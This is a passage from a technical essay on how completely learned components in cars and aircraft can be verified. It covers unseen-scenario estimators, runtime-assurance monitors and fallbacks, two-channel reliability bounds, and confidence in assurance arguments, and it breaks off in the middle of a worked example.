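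The method also covers only one new category at a time. A team with 2,995 observations has a 95% chance of having seen any particular category that occurs with probability 0.001. If there are also 100,000 categories that each occur with probability 10⁻⁶, they together make up 10% of operation, and the team has seen almost none of them.

Celin (2019), in *Data completeness assessment for real-world traffic scenarios*, objected that Hauer's method assumes knowledge of the scenario distribution and of the chance of meeting something new. He instead used estimators that biologists use to count undiscovered species. A well-known one, by Anne Chao, estimates that at least about f₁²/(2f₂) types remain unseen, where f₁ is the number of types that occur exactly once and f₂ the number that occur exactly twice. If four of the runway team's types occur twice, the estimate is at least 12²/(2 × 4) = 18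 unseen types. The data can't be used to set an upper limit, because a great many types could exist that are too rare to appear in 4,000 approaches.

In *Safety assessment of automated vehicles*, de Gelder, Paardekooper and colleagues (2019) at the research organisation TNO measured how complete the data were for a known activity, such as braking. They described each instance of the activity by a few numbers and estimated the distribution of those numbers. They treated the data as more complete when the expected squared error of the estimated distribution was smaller. A team can use this measure to judge when more recordings of braking would add little. But rare, violent braking contributes little to an average squared error, and an activity that nobody has recorded contributes nothing. The 2019 paper left the completeness of the scenario classes for a later paper. Five years on, in their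 work on coverage metrics, de Gelder and colleagues still listed ways to quantify completeness as future research.

### When the search changes what it finds

Software testers use the same statistics for fuzzing, in which a tool runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs. Marcel Böhme treats the parts of the program that an input reaches as species. After a long run without a crash, the probability that the next input reaches new code serves as an upper bound on the probability that it reveals a new bug.

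Good-Turing works directly if the tool generates every input in the same way. Most modern fuzzers don't, because they keep inputs that reached new code and generate variations on them. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021), Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz showed that the standard estimators substantially underestimate the remaining risk for these fuzzers. An engineer who relies on those estimates may stop testing far too early.

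Makers of learned components face a similar problem when they deliberately search for failures. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) describes a test that estimates a vehicle's crash rate and also looks for failure modes outside the predefined scenarios. It uses importance sampling, which draws dangerous encounters more often than they occur and then corrects the estimated crash rate for the oversampling. The raw count of failure modes seen exactly once, which Good-Turing uses, would need a correction too. *NOVA* (2026), on the limits of discovery by AI systems, makes the general point that Good-Turing estimates the unseen mass only for the source that produced the current sample.

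### Koopman's heavy tail

Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued since 2018 that test driving will not find enough of the rare dangerous situations, however many miles a company drives. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) compares two worlds, one with 100 types of unsafe surprise and one with 100,000. In both, a car meets an unsafe surprise every million miles, and the company drives a billion miles and fixes every type it meets. The table adds quantities calculated from his numbers, assuming that all types are equally common and every fix works.

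| | 100 types | 100,000 types |
|---|---|---|
| Miles between encounters with a given type | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Surprises in a billion miles | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Types that the car meets | all 100, almost certainly | about 1,000 |
| Types that it meets exactly once | almost none | about 990 |
| Miles between surprises after the fixes | about 22 billion | 1.01 million |

In the second world, a thousand successful fixes improve safety by 1%, because the probability of a surprise is spread over so many types that removing the ones the car has encountered barely changes the total. Koopman calls this a heavy tail.

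The two worlds are easy to tell apart if someone records which types of surprise repeat. The chance that 30 surprises are all of different types is below 1% in the first world and over 99% in the second, so 30 million miles would be enough to distinguish them, rather than a billion.

A mixture is harder to recognise early on. Suppose half of the surprises come from 50 fairly common types and the other half from 50,000 very rare ones. Fixing the common types doubles the distance between surprises to about two million miles, which looks like steady progress, but then improvement nearly stops. To anticipate this, the company has to track the share of surprises that are of a new type. At the end of the billion miles, about half of the recorded surprises would be of a type that occurred only once, so by the Good-Turing estimate about half of the original surprise rate remains.

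There is little evidence on whether the real distribution of surprises is heavy-tailed or light-tailed. Koopman's own slide has a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found heavy tails in the behaviour of both human and automated drivers, but that result concerns how far behaviour deviates from the usual, not how many types of surprise exist. For conventional programs, *The Search for the Laws of Automatic Random Testing* (2012) found that random tests uncovered faults as if the probabilities of the faults fell off exponentially, which is closer to the light-tailed case.

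Koopman has become more confident since then. He writes in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that, after spending tens of billions of dollars, companies have realised "there are too many edge cases to catch them all". Many edge cases involve only ordinary objects. For example, a person with a hand on a fixed stop sign is about to cross the road, but a person holding a stop sign on a loose pole is directing traffic. Combinations like this multiply quickly, which makes a heavy tail plausible on public roads. Assuming one is less obviously right for a component with a few numerical inputs.

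The argument assumes that each fix removes one type. With a learned component, a fix could address more than one, since training on a few unusual vehicles may help it handle others it has never encountered. A fix may also fail, even for a known and frequent type. Koopman cites a school district's unsuccessful attempt to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses.

### Stopping when nothing new turns up

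If a team fixes its final 1,000 hours of testing in advance and sees no new type of scenario in them, the rule of three puts the arrival rate of new types below 3 per 1,000 hours with 95% confidence. That conclusion doesn't follow if the team instead drives until it has gone 1,000 hours without a new type, because it then picks the period after seeing the results. Suppose new types arrive at a constant average rate of 3 per 1,000 hours. The team will still eventually go 1,000 hours without one, after about 6,400 hours of testing on average, having recorded about 19 new types. In Koopman's second world, the arrival rate stays almost constant, so this stopping rule would end testing there by luck.

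Saturation also requires independent observations. Suppose a parade blocks a road once and ten test cars record it. The parade is a rare type, but it appears ten times in the log, so it doesn't count towards f₁. If every rare event is recorded several times, f₁ and the estimated missing mass are both zero. The team should count the parade as one observation. A citywide power cut is a more serious example. Koopman points out in *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?* that if 98% of a fleet of 1,000 cars can handle it, a lot of cars will still be in trouble. That would be about 20 cars at once.

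The most fragile assumption is that the future resembles the sample. A team can reach saturation in August and meet several new types on the first day of snow. A new city has the same effect, and a small share of new operation can dominate the total. If the airline moves 10% of its approaches to airports where one approach in five is of an unrecorded type, the missing mass rises from 0.3% to

*0.9 × 0.3% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.3%*

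and nothing in the original records would have indicated it. de Gelder and his 2024 co-authors distinguish the ODD from the "target operational domain", the conditions that a vehicle will actually meet. How well one covers the other is a further question that they leave open.

New software can change the situations a car encounters. A car that brakes more hesitantly gets overtaken more often, so it meets different traffic. The old list of types may also be too coarse for the new network. If the old network handled wet and dry tarmac equally well, the team had little reason to list them separately, but the retrained one may fail on only one of them. In a reply in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Koopman says that software updates, perhaps weekly, and changes in the environment could each invalidate earlier driving experience.

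### What the estimate is worth

Defenders of these estimates can say that they make it possible to state honestly how much has not been seen. "We estimate that 0.3% of approaches will be of a type we have not recorded" is more informative than a full table of bins, and new data can show it to be wrong. About three of the next 1,000 approaches from the same source should be of a new type. If thirty are, either the source has changed or the records were not independent.

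Critics reply that the figure only reflects how the categories were chosen. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) says that "completeness guarantees cannot be given" for scenario classes chosen by experts. A set of categories always looks complete if the categories are broad enough, as when every landing counts as the single type "a landing".

The critics seem right about the level of the estimate. An assessor can't interpret 0.3% without seeing the list of types and knowing who wrote it, and when. Their criticism is weaker for changes over time, because a rise from 0.3% to 2% with the same list means something has changed, even if the list is poor.

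Koopman's argument has the same weakness, since whether a car faces 100 types of surprise or 100,000 also depends on how they are counted. His team once found a perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones. Raincoats and work vests could count as one type or two. A sensible rule is to count surprises as one type if a single fix removes them all. The categories then depend on how the system responds to a fix rather than on what engineers imagine, although the team can apply the rule only after trying the fix.

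This definition is most useful after release, when surprises keep occurring and engineers keep fixing them. A manufacturer can report the number of surprises per million miles and the share that earlier fixes should have prevented. If the rate falls as fixes accumulate, the tail is light enough for the process to work. If the rate stays level and nearly every surprise is new, the tail is heavy. If it stays level because old surprises return, the fixes are failing. But the manufacturer has to find the surprises first. Koopman warns that learned components tend to be overconfident in these situations, so a count based on the component's own uncertainty estimates will be too low. People would also have to review a random sample of ordinary operation.

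Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, propose releasing a vehicle when its expected safety is acceptable but still uncertain, provided that feedback from the road will reliably and quickly reduce the uncertainty. The surprise rate is one such kind of feedback. A large fleet would soon know its surprise rate quite accurately in either of Koopman's worlds, but knowing about past surprises would do much to prevent the next one only in the first world.

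## Limiting what the learned component can do

If a manufacturer can't find every unexpected behavior in a learned component, it can try to prevent those behaviors from causing harm. Engineers surround the component with conventional software that can overrule it, verify that software completely, and rely on it for the system's safety. According to Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), the learned component "may still contain surprises", but the architecture keeps them from affecting safety.

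If this works, the completeness claim has to cover only a monitor, a switch and a fallback, which are ordinary software with written requirements, and not the network's weights. Retraining the network doesn't require revisiting the claim, because the claim doesn't depend on how the network behaves.

### From sorting lists to flying aircraft

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and others introduced in the 1990s. Sha explains the idea in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* with two sorting programs, one fast but too complex to verify and the other slow but proven correct. A small verified wrapper lets the fast program rearrange the list but not change its contents, then checks that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the output is always correct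 regardless of who wrote the fast program.

Checking that a list is in order is much easier than sorting it. Steering commands have no equally simple check, so Simplex checks whether the simple controller could still recover the system after the complex controller's command. If it could, Simplex allows the command. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight controller should stay within the range that a simpler one can handle. The simpler one uses control laws from the 747, which had been in service for over 25 years.

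The complex controller can also be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an F-16 student pilot who passed out in a hard turn in May 2016. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The rescue worked without anyone having verified the student.

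### When a braking car has to switch

Hobbs and colleagues distinguish states that break no safety rule now from the recoverable region, which is the set of states in which the system can go on obeying the rules. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. The size of the recoverable region depends on the fallback.

Suppose the fallback brakes at 6 m/s² after a delay of half a second. At a speed of v metres per second, it needs a distance of

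*0.5v + v²/12 metres*

or 43.3 metres at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The monitor can't wait until the gap is that short, because it checks only at intervals. If it checks ten times a second and the learned controller could accelerate at 3 m/s² in between, the car might be 2 metres closer and slightly faster at the next check. The monitor therefore has to switch at 46.5 metres. It doesn't need to predict what the learned controller will do, because it allows for the worst. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes monitors that analyse the system's possible future behaviour in this way during operation.

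The calculation depends on how hard the car can brake. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 3 m/s², switching at 46.5 metres leads to a collision at about 48 km/h, even though the monitor's code works as specified. The engineers could always assume wet roads, but the fallback would then take over at about 80 metres even on dry ones. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich et al., 2026) addresses this trade-off for mobile robots. It describes a system that calculates the safe region for the current context and can switch between several fallbacks.

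### The architecture in ASTM F3269

Aviation has a published standard for such designs, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), or F3269-21. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, explain the architecture as it stood in the draft of that edition:

1. An input manager checks incoming data for validity and consistency.
2. A safety monitor compares the aircraft's behaviour, or the learned component's output, with a trigger threshold.
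3. If the threshold is crossed, a switch hands control to a recovery function.
4. The recovery function keeps the aircraft in a safe state. Control may return to the learned component later, with enough margin to prevent rapid switching back and forth.

The conventional parts must meet the assurance level the function requires, so a level A function needs a level A monitor and fallback.

The standard calls its form of completeness "RTA system coverage" (RTA stands for run-time assurance). Every operating point of the learned component must have a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. Where either is missing, the designer must add it or forbid operation there. This is stronger than covering the ODD with tests, because a covered point has a protection rather than a passing test result. But the designer also chooses the dimensions that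 define these points, such as speed or sensor range, and can leave one out.

Cofer reports that Collins Aerospace demonstrated the approach with two test aircraft. A neural network and a conventional backup each planned a way around the other aircraft. A monitor predicted where each plan would lead and selected one. The engineers also tested a deliberately defective network, which was sensible because a good network would seldom make the monitor intervene.

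### Multiplying by the chance of imperfection

The monitor or the fallback could also contain faults. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, calculate how much a simple second channel improves reliability when nobody can be certain it is free of faults.

The problem arose with the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The primary one has about 100,000 lines of code and had to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The secondary one is hard-wired and so simple that it might plausibly have no design faults at all. Littlewood and Rushby show that

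*P(both fail on a demand) ≤ p_A × p_B*

where p_A is the probability that the complex channel fails on a random demand, and p_B is the probability that the simple channel is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail.

The system fails only if the complex channel fails and the simple one is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby conservatively assume that an imperfect simple channel fails whenever the complex one does. Whether the simple channel is imperfect is a fixed fact about its design, so knowing it doesn't help predict whether the complex channel will fail on a particular demand. Given the probability p_A that the complex channel fails on a demand and the probability p_B that the simple channel is imperfect, the two events are therefore independent, and the system's probability of failure on a demand is at most p_A × p_B. With p_A = 10⁻³ and p_B = 10⁻², the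 bound is 10⁻⁵.

The difference between p_B and a failure rate matters. If the second channel were known to fail on one demand in 100, those demands could include every one on which the first channel fails, and the system's failure rate would then be no better than 10⁻³.

This approach needs far fewer tests. An observer with no prior opinion reaches a failure probability of 10⁻³ after 998 successful demands, by the formula (n + 1)/(n + 2), while reaching 10⁻⁵ by testing alone would take almost 100,000. The learned component still has to be fairly good, because if nothing is known about it, p_A is 1 and the bound is only 10⁻². Hobbs and colleagues likewise warn that run-time assurance does not remove the need for some confidence in the main controller.

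The product is legitimate only under certain conditions:

- Either channel can bring the system to a safe state by itself.
- The estimate of p_A comes from tests that follow the operational profile, with a reliable source of right answers.
- The simple channel is a candidate for perfection on every demand. A network with a known error rate doesn't qualify, and a single failure in the final tests rules out any channel.
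- The safety properties that define "perfect" are the right ones.
- Assessors' doubts about the two channels are unrelated, or the calculation allows for the connection.

The last condition is difficult to meet. If the complex channel fails in testing, assessors may wonder whether the whole team misunderstood the requirements, which would also cast doubt on the simple channel. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, return to this problem in later work. Littlewood and Rushby's own remedy is to add a term C for causes common to both channels:

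*P(both fail) ≤ C + p_A × p_B*

They suggest 10⁻⁵ as a cautious value for C, which makes the total 2 × 10⁻⁵. Improving both channels to 10⁻⁴ would lower the product to 10⁻⁸ but leave the total just above 10⁻⁵, still far above aviation's 10⁻⁹ per hour.

Another rule avoids C by multiplying the claims and adding the doubts. An assessor who is 95% confident that p_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that p_B is below 10⁻⁴ can be 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸. The rule puts no limit on the failure probability in the other 15% of cases.

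There is also little experience in estimating p_B. In 2012, Littlewood and Rushby considered 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴ credible for a simple, thoroughly analysed channel, but wrote that nobody really knew what values assessors would settle on.

### Shared sensors and false alarms

In most of these designs, the learned component runs the system alone until a monitor objects. Littlewood and Rushby give a similar bound for this arrangement:

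*rate of undetected failures ≤ M + F × P*

Here F is the failure rate of the main component, P is the probability that the monitor is imperfect, and M is the rate of failures from anything they share. Suppose the learned component fails once in 1,000 hours, P is 10⁻³, and a shared altimeter gives a dangerously wrong reading once in 100,000 hours. F × P is then 10⁻⁶ per hour, but the total is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour because the altimeter adds 10⁻⁵. A monitor ten times better would lower the total by only 8%. A second altimeter of a different design, used only by the monitor, would help far more.

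The monitor can also intervene when there is no fault. On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, an Airbus A300 was stalling repeatedly when a monitor detected it rolling at more than 40 degrees per second. The designers had considered such readings implausible, so the monitor was designed to treat them as a failed data connection, and it triggered a reset. The pilots' main displays went blank while they were trying to recover. A proof of the monitor's code would not have exposed the problem, because the code met its requirements and the requirements themselves treated an extreme but real manoeuvre as a fault.

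Designers sometimes deal with false alarms by restricting the monitor. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped on the way from Hong Kong to London because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate device monitored fuel levels, but the warning computer ignored its low-fuel alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed. One of them was judged healthy enough to be in charge even though its commands never reached the pumps. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers restricted the alarm because the fuel computers had better data and the simpler device might raise false alarms. A monitor that checked whether fuel was badly distributed between the tanks would have raised the alarm earlier and probably wouldn't have needed this restriction.

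### When there is nowhere safe to go

An aircraft in flight has no equivalent to shutting down a reactor. The runway detector's natural fallback is to abandon the landing and climb away, which requires enough height, engine power and fuel for another attempt. An aircraft that is short of fuel may have to land even if the monitor flags the detector's output as unreliable. The coverage rule in F3269 forbids using the detector in that situation, but it doesn't provide another way to land.

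Some designs have a fallback that depends on the land below being unpopulated. Nagarajan and colleagues describe an unmanned cargo aircraft that ends its flight if it leaves a permitted area, so that it doesn't reach populated land. Other designs rely on a person, such as one they describe in which a pilot can take over if both a learned autopilot and its recovery function fail. That helps only if the pilot is alert and has time to act, and nobody can prove either in advance.

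### A monitor for a camera

The monitor needs only the aircraft's position to enforce a geofence, but to check the runway detector it would have to determine whether the image really contains a runway. It could compare the detector's output with an airport map and the aircraft's position from satellite navigation, which would expose a motorway mistaken for a runway. The map won't show a lorry on the tarmac or crosses painted last week to mark the runway closed. If the map and position were accurate enough to check everything the camera contributes, the aircraft could land without the camera.

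A simpler question about the scene may still be enough to prevent some accidents. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, build on a design for cars in which a conventional program checks the learned obstacle detector using LiDAR, a laser scanner. The program only determines whether something is there, not what it is. It is guaranteed to detect an obstacle of height y at distance x if

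*y ≥ kx + b*

where k and b depend on the scanner and the program's settings. As an illustration, take k = 0.01 and b = 0.2 metres. The guarantee then covers an obstacle 60 cm tall from 40 metres away. With the brakes from the earlier example, the car could stop in time from about 69 km/h. For an obstacle 30 cm tall, the distance is 10 metres and the speed 30 km/h. Anything under 20 cm is never covered. A car that relies on this guarantee therefore needs both a speed limit and a decision about which obstacles are too small to matter.

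In the earlier version of the design, the only response was a full stop, which could be dangerous on a motorway. Bansal and colleagues have the conventional layer first report the violated limit to the learned layer, which can then generate another action. The conventional layer checks the new action and overrides it if it's still unsafe.

They also let the conventional layer use the learned component's lane detection, which safety standards normally prohibit. They justify this with a model of how errors spread, in which lane detection and obstacle detection are independent because neither uses the other's output, so a mistake in one can't spread to the other. But both may use the same sensor data, and glare or dirt could cause errors in both.

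### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

If nobody can define a safe envelope in terms of trusted measurements, the monitor can instead check whether an input resembles the training data. Cofer lists these "out-of-distribution" monitors among tools for trustworthy machine learning. They may measure how unusual the network's internal response is, as surprise adequacy does, or how much several networks disagree. Bansal and colleagues note that estimates of a network's uncertainty can flag unreliable outputs but give no deterministic guarantee.

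These monitors have two error rates, and lowering one usually raises the other. A common way to compare them is to set the threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs pass, then count how many unfamiliar ones also pass. Suppose the runway team's monitor misses 10% of unfamiliar approaches at that setting, and 0.3% of approaches are of an unfamiliar type. The results for 10,000 approaches would be:

| | Flagged | Passed |
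|---|---|---|
| 30 unfamiliar approaches | 27 | 3 |
| 9,970 familiar approaches | about 499 | about 9,471 |

About 95% of the alarms are false. If each alarm makes the aircraft abandon its landing, the airline will soon ask for a higher threshold, and more unfamiliar approaches will go undetected.

The missed-detection rate is also hard to use in a safety argument because it depends on which unfamiliar inputs the team collects to measure it. A monitor that catches 90% of fog and snow images may catch far fewer images of wildfire smoke. A monitor that reads the network's internal responses can also miss inputs that the network misinterprets. If the network responds to a snow-covered field as it does to a runway, the monitor has no unusual response to detect.

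The two error rates therefore can't be multiplied. If the network fails on 20% of unfamiliar approaches and the monitor misses 10% of them, the product is 2%, but the network could fail unnoticed on as many as 10%. Littlewood and Rushby's result doesn't help, because a monitor with a known missed-detection rate is certainly imperfect. Monitors of this kind also aren't designed to catch the network's errors on familiar inputs.

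### Joining proofs to tests with ScenicProver

Conventional parts can also help without an override. In compositional verification, engineers give each part a contract, which states what the part guarantees and under what assumptions. They prove some contracts, test others, and combine the results into a claim about the whole system. If a part changes but its contract doesn't, they need to recheck only that part against its contract.

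*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for this and tries it on simulated emergency braking. The car uses the median reading of three distance sensors. The radar's accuracy is guaranteed if the car in front is wide enough, and the laser's is guaranteed if there is no rain or snow. The camera, which represents a learned component, has no guarantee.

When both guarantees apply, two of the three readings are within a certain error of the truth, so the median is too, however wrong the camera is. Vin and colleagues prove this part in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The proof covers 35% of the simulated scenes, so they can spend all their testing time on the other 65%.

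They also prove that the controller brakes fully whenever the measured distance is too short, and assume that the brakes then slow the car as required with a probability of at least 99%. To combine two contracts, the tool adds up their possible failures. If they hold with probabilities of at least p₁ and p₂, both hold with a probability of at least

*p₁ + p₂ − 1*

With eight hours of simulation, the combined method established at 99.8% confidence that the car keeps its distance with a probability of at least 94.59%. Testing without the sensor guarantees gave a lower bound of 91.55% in the same time, which the combined method passed within 15 minutes. In a second case study, a drone flying along a wall in wind, the bound rose from 99.61% to 99.81%. An AI coding tool wrote the drone's proofs in a few minutes. Lean checks each proof against a statement generated from the contracts, so using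 the tool doesn't weaken the proofs.

Despite the gain, a bound of 94.59% still allows a failure in about one scene in 18. More testing can't raise the bound above 99% because of the assumption about the brakes. Vin and colleagues also assume that the pieces of evidence are independent, and their result applies only to the simulated system.

The most important simplification is the camera. The simulated camera reports the true distance plus a little random noise instead of using a neural network, so it works equally well in all weather. This nearly perfect camera can compensate when snow corrupts the laser's readings. A real camera might fail in the same snow, and the median of two bad readings and one good one can be badly wrong. The proof for the 35% would still hold, because it requires no assumption about the camera, but the test results for the 65% would no longer be valid. To replace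 them, a manufacturer would have to test the actual network in realistic snow, subject to the statistical limits of any such test.

Contracts also depend on conditions that may change after the proof is finished. If the laser's guarantee excludes rain, the car should be able to detect rain. Otherwise it may keep relying on a guarantee that no longer holds. This risk can be greater than the average failure rate suggests, because a bound of 5.41% failures over all scenes allows up to 8.3% in scenes outside the guaranteed conditions, and even more in a particular kind of bad weather.

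In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) propose attaching a run-time monitor to each such assumption in the assurance case. When a monitor detects a violation, the corresponding claim is marked "reopened" until someone supplies new evidence. They illustrate the idea with a robot that inspects a nuclear store, but have so far implemented only the part that works before deployment. A monitor for rain would be fairly easy to add to the braking system, but one for worn brakes would be harder, because the car can measure how well it stops only when it brakes hard.

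## Joining the evidence into one argument

By the end of development, a team may have a proof for some inputs, a table of tested conditions, a bound on the failure rate and a monitor. To claim that verification is complete, the team still has to argue in the assurance case that these results together leave nothing out. That argument often depends on an unstated premise.

### A pedestrian detector in the AMLAS template

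AMLAS, a method from the University of York, provides templates for the part of an assurance case that concerns a learned component. One of the examples that Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, use is a car's pedestrian detector. The safety analysis of the whole car gives the detector one requirement: from 50 metres away, it must identify pedestrians on or close to a crossing in their correct position. The developers translate this into requirements that they can test a network against, such as:

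- P1: It locates the specified feature in each image to within 5 pixels.
- P2: It identifies the presence of any person in the defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93.
- R1: It performs as required across a defined range of lighting.
- R2: It identifies a person whatever their pose.

The table fills in the template for this detector. A step is deductive if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are, and inductive if the premises only make it more likely. (AMLAS does not label its steps this way.)

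| Part of the template | Content for the pedestrian detector | Kind of inference |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | The detector meets its allocated requirement in the stated environment | |
| Context | Descriptions of the roads, the car, the detector and the requirement | None; it fixes what the claim is about |
| Assumption | The car's safety analysis gave the detector the right requirement | None; the case for the whole car must support it |
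| Translation | Expert review and simulation show that P1, P2, R1 and R2 are a valid development of the requirement | Inductive |
| Split | The detector meets all four, so it meets the allocated requirement | Deductive only if the four are exhaustive |
| Tests | The detector meets R1 on images that its developers never saw, so it meets R1 on the road | Inductive |
| Test conditions | The images are sufficient to check R1, and the test computer resembles the car's | Inductive |
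| Proof (optional) | A solver proves a formal property of the network, and the property captures R1 | Deductive for the property, inductive for R1 |

The split depends on the premise that the four requirements cover everything in the allocated requirement. The template has no separate entry for this premise, and the nearest is the claim that the translation is valid. *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems*, by Picardi, Paterson and colleagues, describes an earlier version of the method and explicitly asks developers to show that the requirements are complete. Hawkins and colleagues warn that in an open environment "a credible, let alone complete" set of requirements is very hard to formalise.

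Suppose a detector misses everyone in a yellow raincoat but is nearly perfect otherwise. If such people make up less than 7% of those at crossings, the detector can satisfy all four requirements, because none of them concerns clothing.

Hawkins and colleagues suggest simulating a system that meets the stated requirements and observing what happens. This might reveal a missing requirement, but only if the simulated detector makes its permitted errors in the most harmful way. The car will hit some pedestrians if the engineers concentrate the 7% of errors on one kind of pedestrian, but if they scatter the errors randomly over people and images, the car will usually detect a missed pedestrian in the next image.

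### Listing the doubts instead

Another way to defend the premise is to look for reasons why it might be false. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, in *Eliminative Induction*, base confidence in an assurance case on the elimination of doubts. Goodenough (2015), in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, defines confidence as "absence of doubt". A doubt can concern a claim, the evidence for it, or the inference between them. For R1, the lighting requirement, a team might write down:

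- The claim: there is a level of dusk at which the detector misses people.
- The evidence: labellers skipped people they could barely see, so the test never counted the hardest cases.
- The inference: the detector works in every steady level of light but fails for a second when the car leaves a tunnel.

The team can act on each doubt, for example by relabelling the dark images or driving through tunnels. When the team has evidence against a doubt, it removes the doubt and becomes more confident.

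But Goodenough's definition requires an eliminative argument to identify *all* sources of doubt, so it again depends on an exhaustive list. Removing nine of ten listed doubts does not justify 90% confidence, because the tenth may matter more than the other nine, or the list may be incomplete. The practical advantage is that an outsider can add to a list of doubts without knowing how the network works. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) offers a starting point, compiled from publicly available safety cases. The paper leaves tests with users to future work, and its taxonomy is likely to miss doubts that those safety cases also missed.

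### Assurance 2.0 and its standard of proof

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020) calls for arguments built mostly from deductive steps, with a systematic search for defeaters. The developer makes a step deductive by attaching a "sideclaim" that states when the step is valid. For a split, the sideclaim states that the parts are disjoint and complete, and it needs its own supporting argument. The pedestrian detector's missing premise would therefore appear in the case as a claim that an assessor could reject.

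In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) show that an argument split over two hazards needs at least three branches, because both hazards may occur together. It may need a fourth for a hazard that recurs while the system is still dealing with its first occurrence. They suggest treating the third branch as "everything else". This makes the list exhaustive by definition, but the team then has to find evidence about everything else.

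Their standard for the finished case is *indefeasibility*, meaning that no credible new information would change the assessment. The team must defeat every defeater or accept it as a residual doubt whose risk is negligible, or minor and manageable in total. For example, ten warnings that a code-analysis tool could not resolve might be acceptable, but not a hundred.

The claim "our list of hazards is complete" can hardly meet this standard for a learned component on public roads. Manufacturers expect to discover new situations after release, and one of them could easily change the assessment. The narrower claim "the list contains every hazard that these three methods had found by 1 March" has a better chance, because a hazard discovered in April would not refute it. The developer would then have to accept undiscovered hazards as a residual doubt and argue that their risk is small, which requires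 estimates such as the missing mass.

### Putting a number on confidence

An assessor may want to know how confident a case should make them. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate this only after checking the logic and dealing with the defeaters. The difficulty is visible in their example of a claim supported by three others, in which the assessor has confidence 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80. The result depends on how the three are related:

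| Relation between the supporting claims | Calculation | Confidence in the main claim |
|---|---|---|
| All must be true; nothing known about dependence | 1 − (0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20) | 0.55 |
| All must be true; independent | 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Each covers its own equal share of the situations | average of the three | 0.85 |
| All address the same doubts | largest of the three | 0.90 |
| Independent grounds for the same conclusion | 1 − 0.10 × 0.15 × 0.20 | 0.997 |

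They recommend averaging confidence, weighted by importance, when a claim is split by hazard, component or operating condition. This suits a claim about the next trip, on which only one of the listed situations will apply, but not the claim that the detector meets all its requirements. An assessor who is 95% sure of one requirement and 50% sure of another can be at most 50% sure of both, but the average with equal weights is 72.5%.

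In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) tested 12 earlier methods by making small changes to their inventors' examples. They found implausible results for nine methods and had no suitable worked example for the other three.

In one example, a system has 21 hazards, and the evidence for one of them is very poor. The method rates the overall safety claim at 0.77, compared with 0.80 when the evidence for that hazard is good, and accepts it. If the analyst describes 19 of the well-supported hazards as a single hazard, the rating drops to 0.08 and the method rejects the claim, although the system and the evidence are the same.

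In another example, the case for a system's safety is that engineers eliminated hazards A and B. When confidence that the list of hazards is complete falls from 99.9% to 0.1%, the method lowers confidence in safety only from 90% to 86%. An assessor who trusted that result would have almost no reason to check how the list was compiled.

Bloomfield and Rushby avoid this result by multiplying by the confidence in the sideclaim, so confidence in safety can never exceed confidence that the list is complete. With 90% confidence that the listed hazards are gone and 85% that the list is complete, confidence in safety is 76.5%. They answer the 21-hazard example by pointing out that reviewers would reject the poorly supported claim before anyone calculated confidence.

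That answer depends on reviewers noticing the weak claim. The method also does not specify how much confidence is enough. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies Assurance 2.0 to the misuse of AI for cyberattacks, concludes that practitioners have to set the thresholds themselves.

### Two test campaigns with the same labels

Evidence often looks stronger than it is because separate results have a common source. Suppose a team thinks there is a 20% chance that its detector has a serious flaw. A sound detector would pass any test campaign, and a flawed one would pass a given campaign 10% of the time. If two campaigns are independent, a flawed detector passes both only 1% of the time. After two passes, the chance that the detector is flawed is

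*0.2 × 0.01 / (0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8) ≈ 0.25%*

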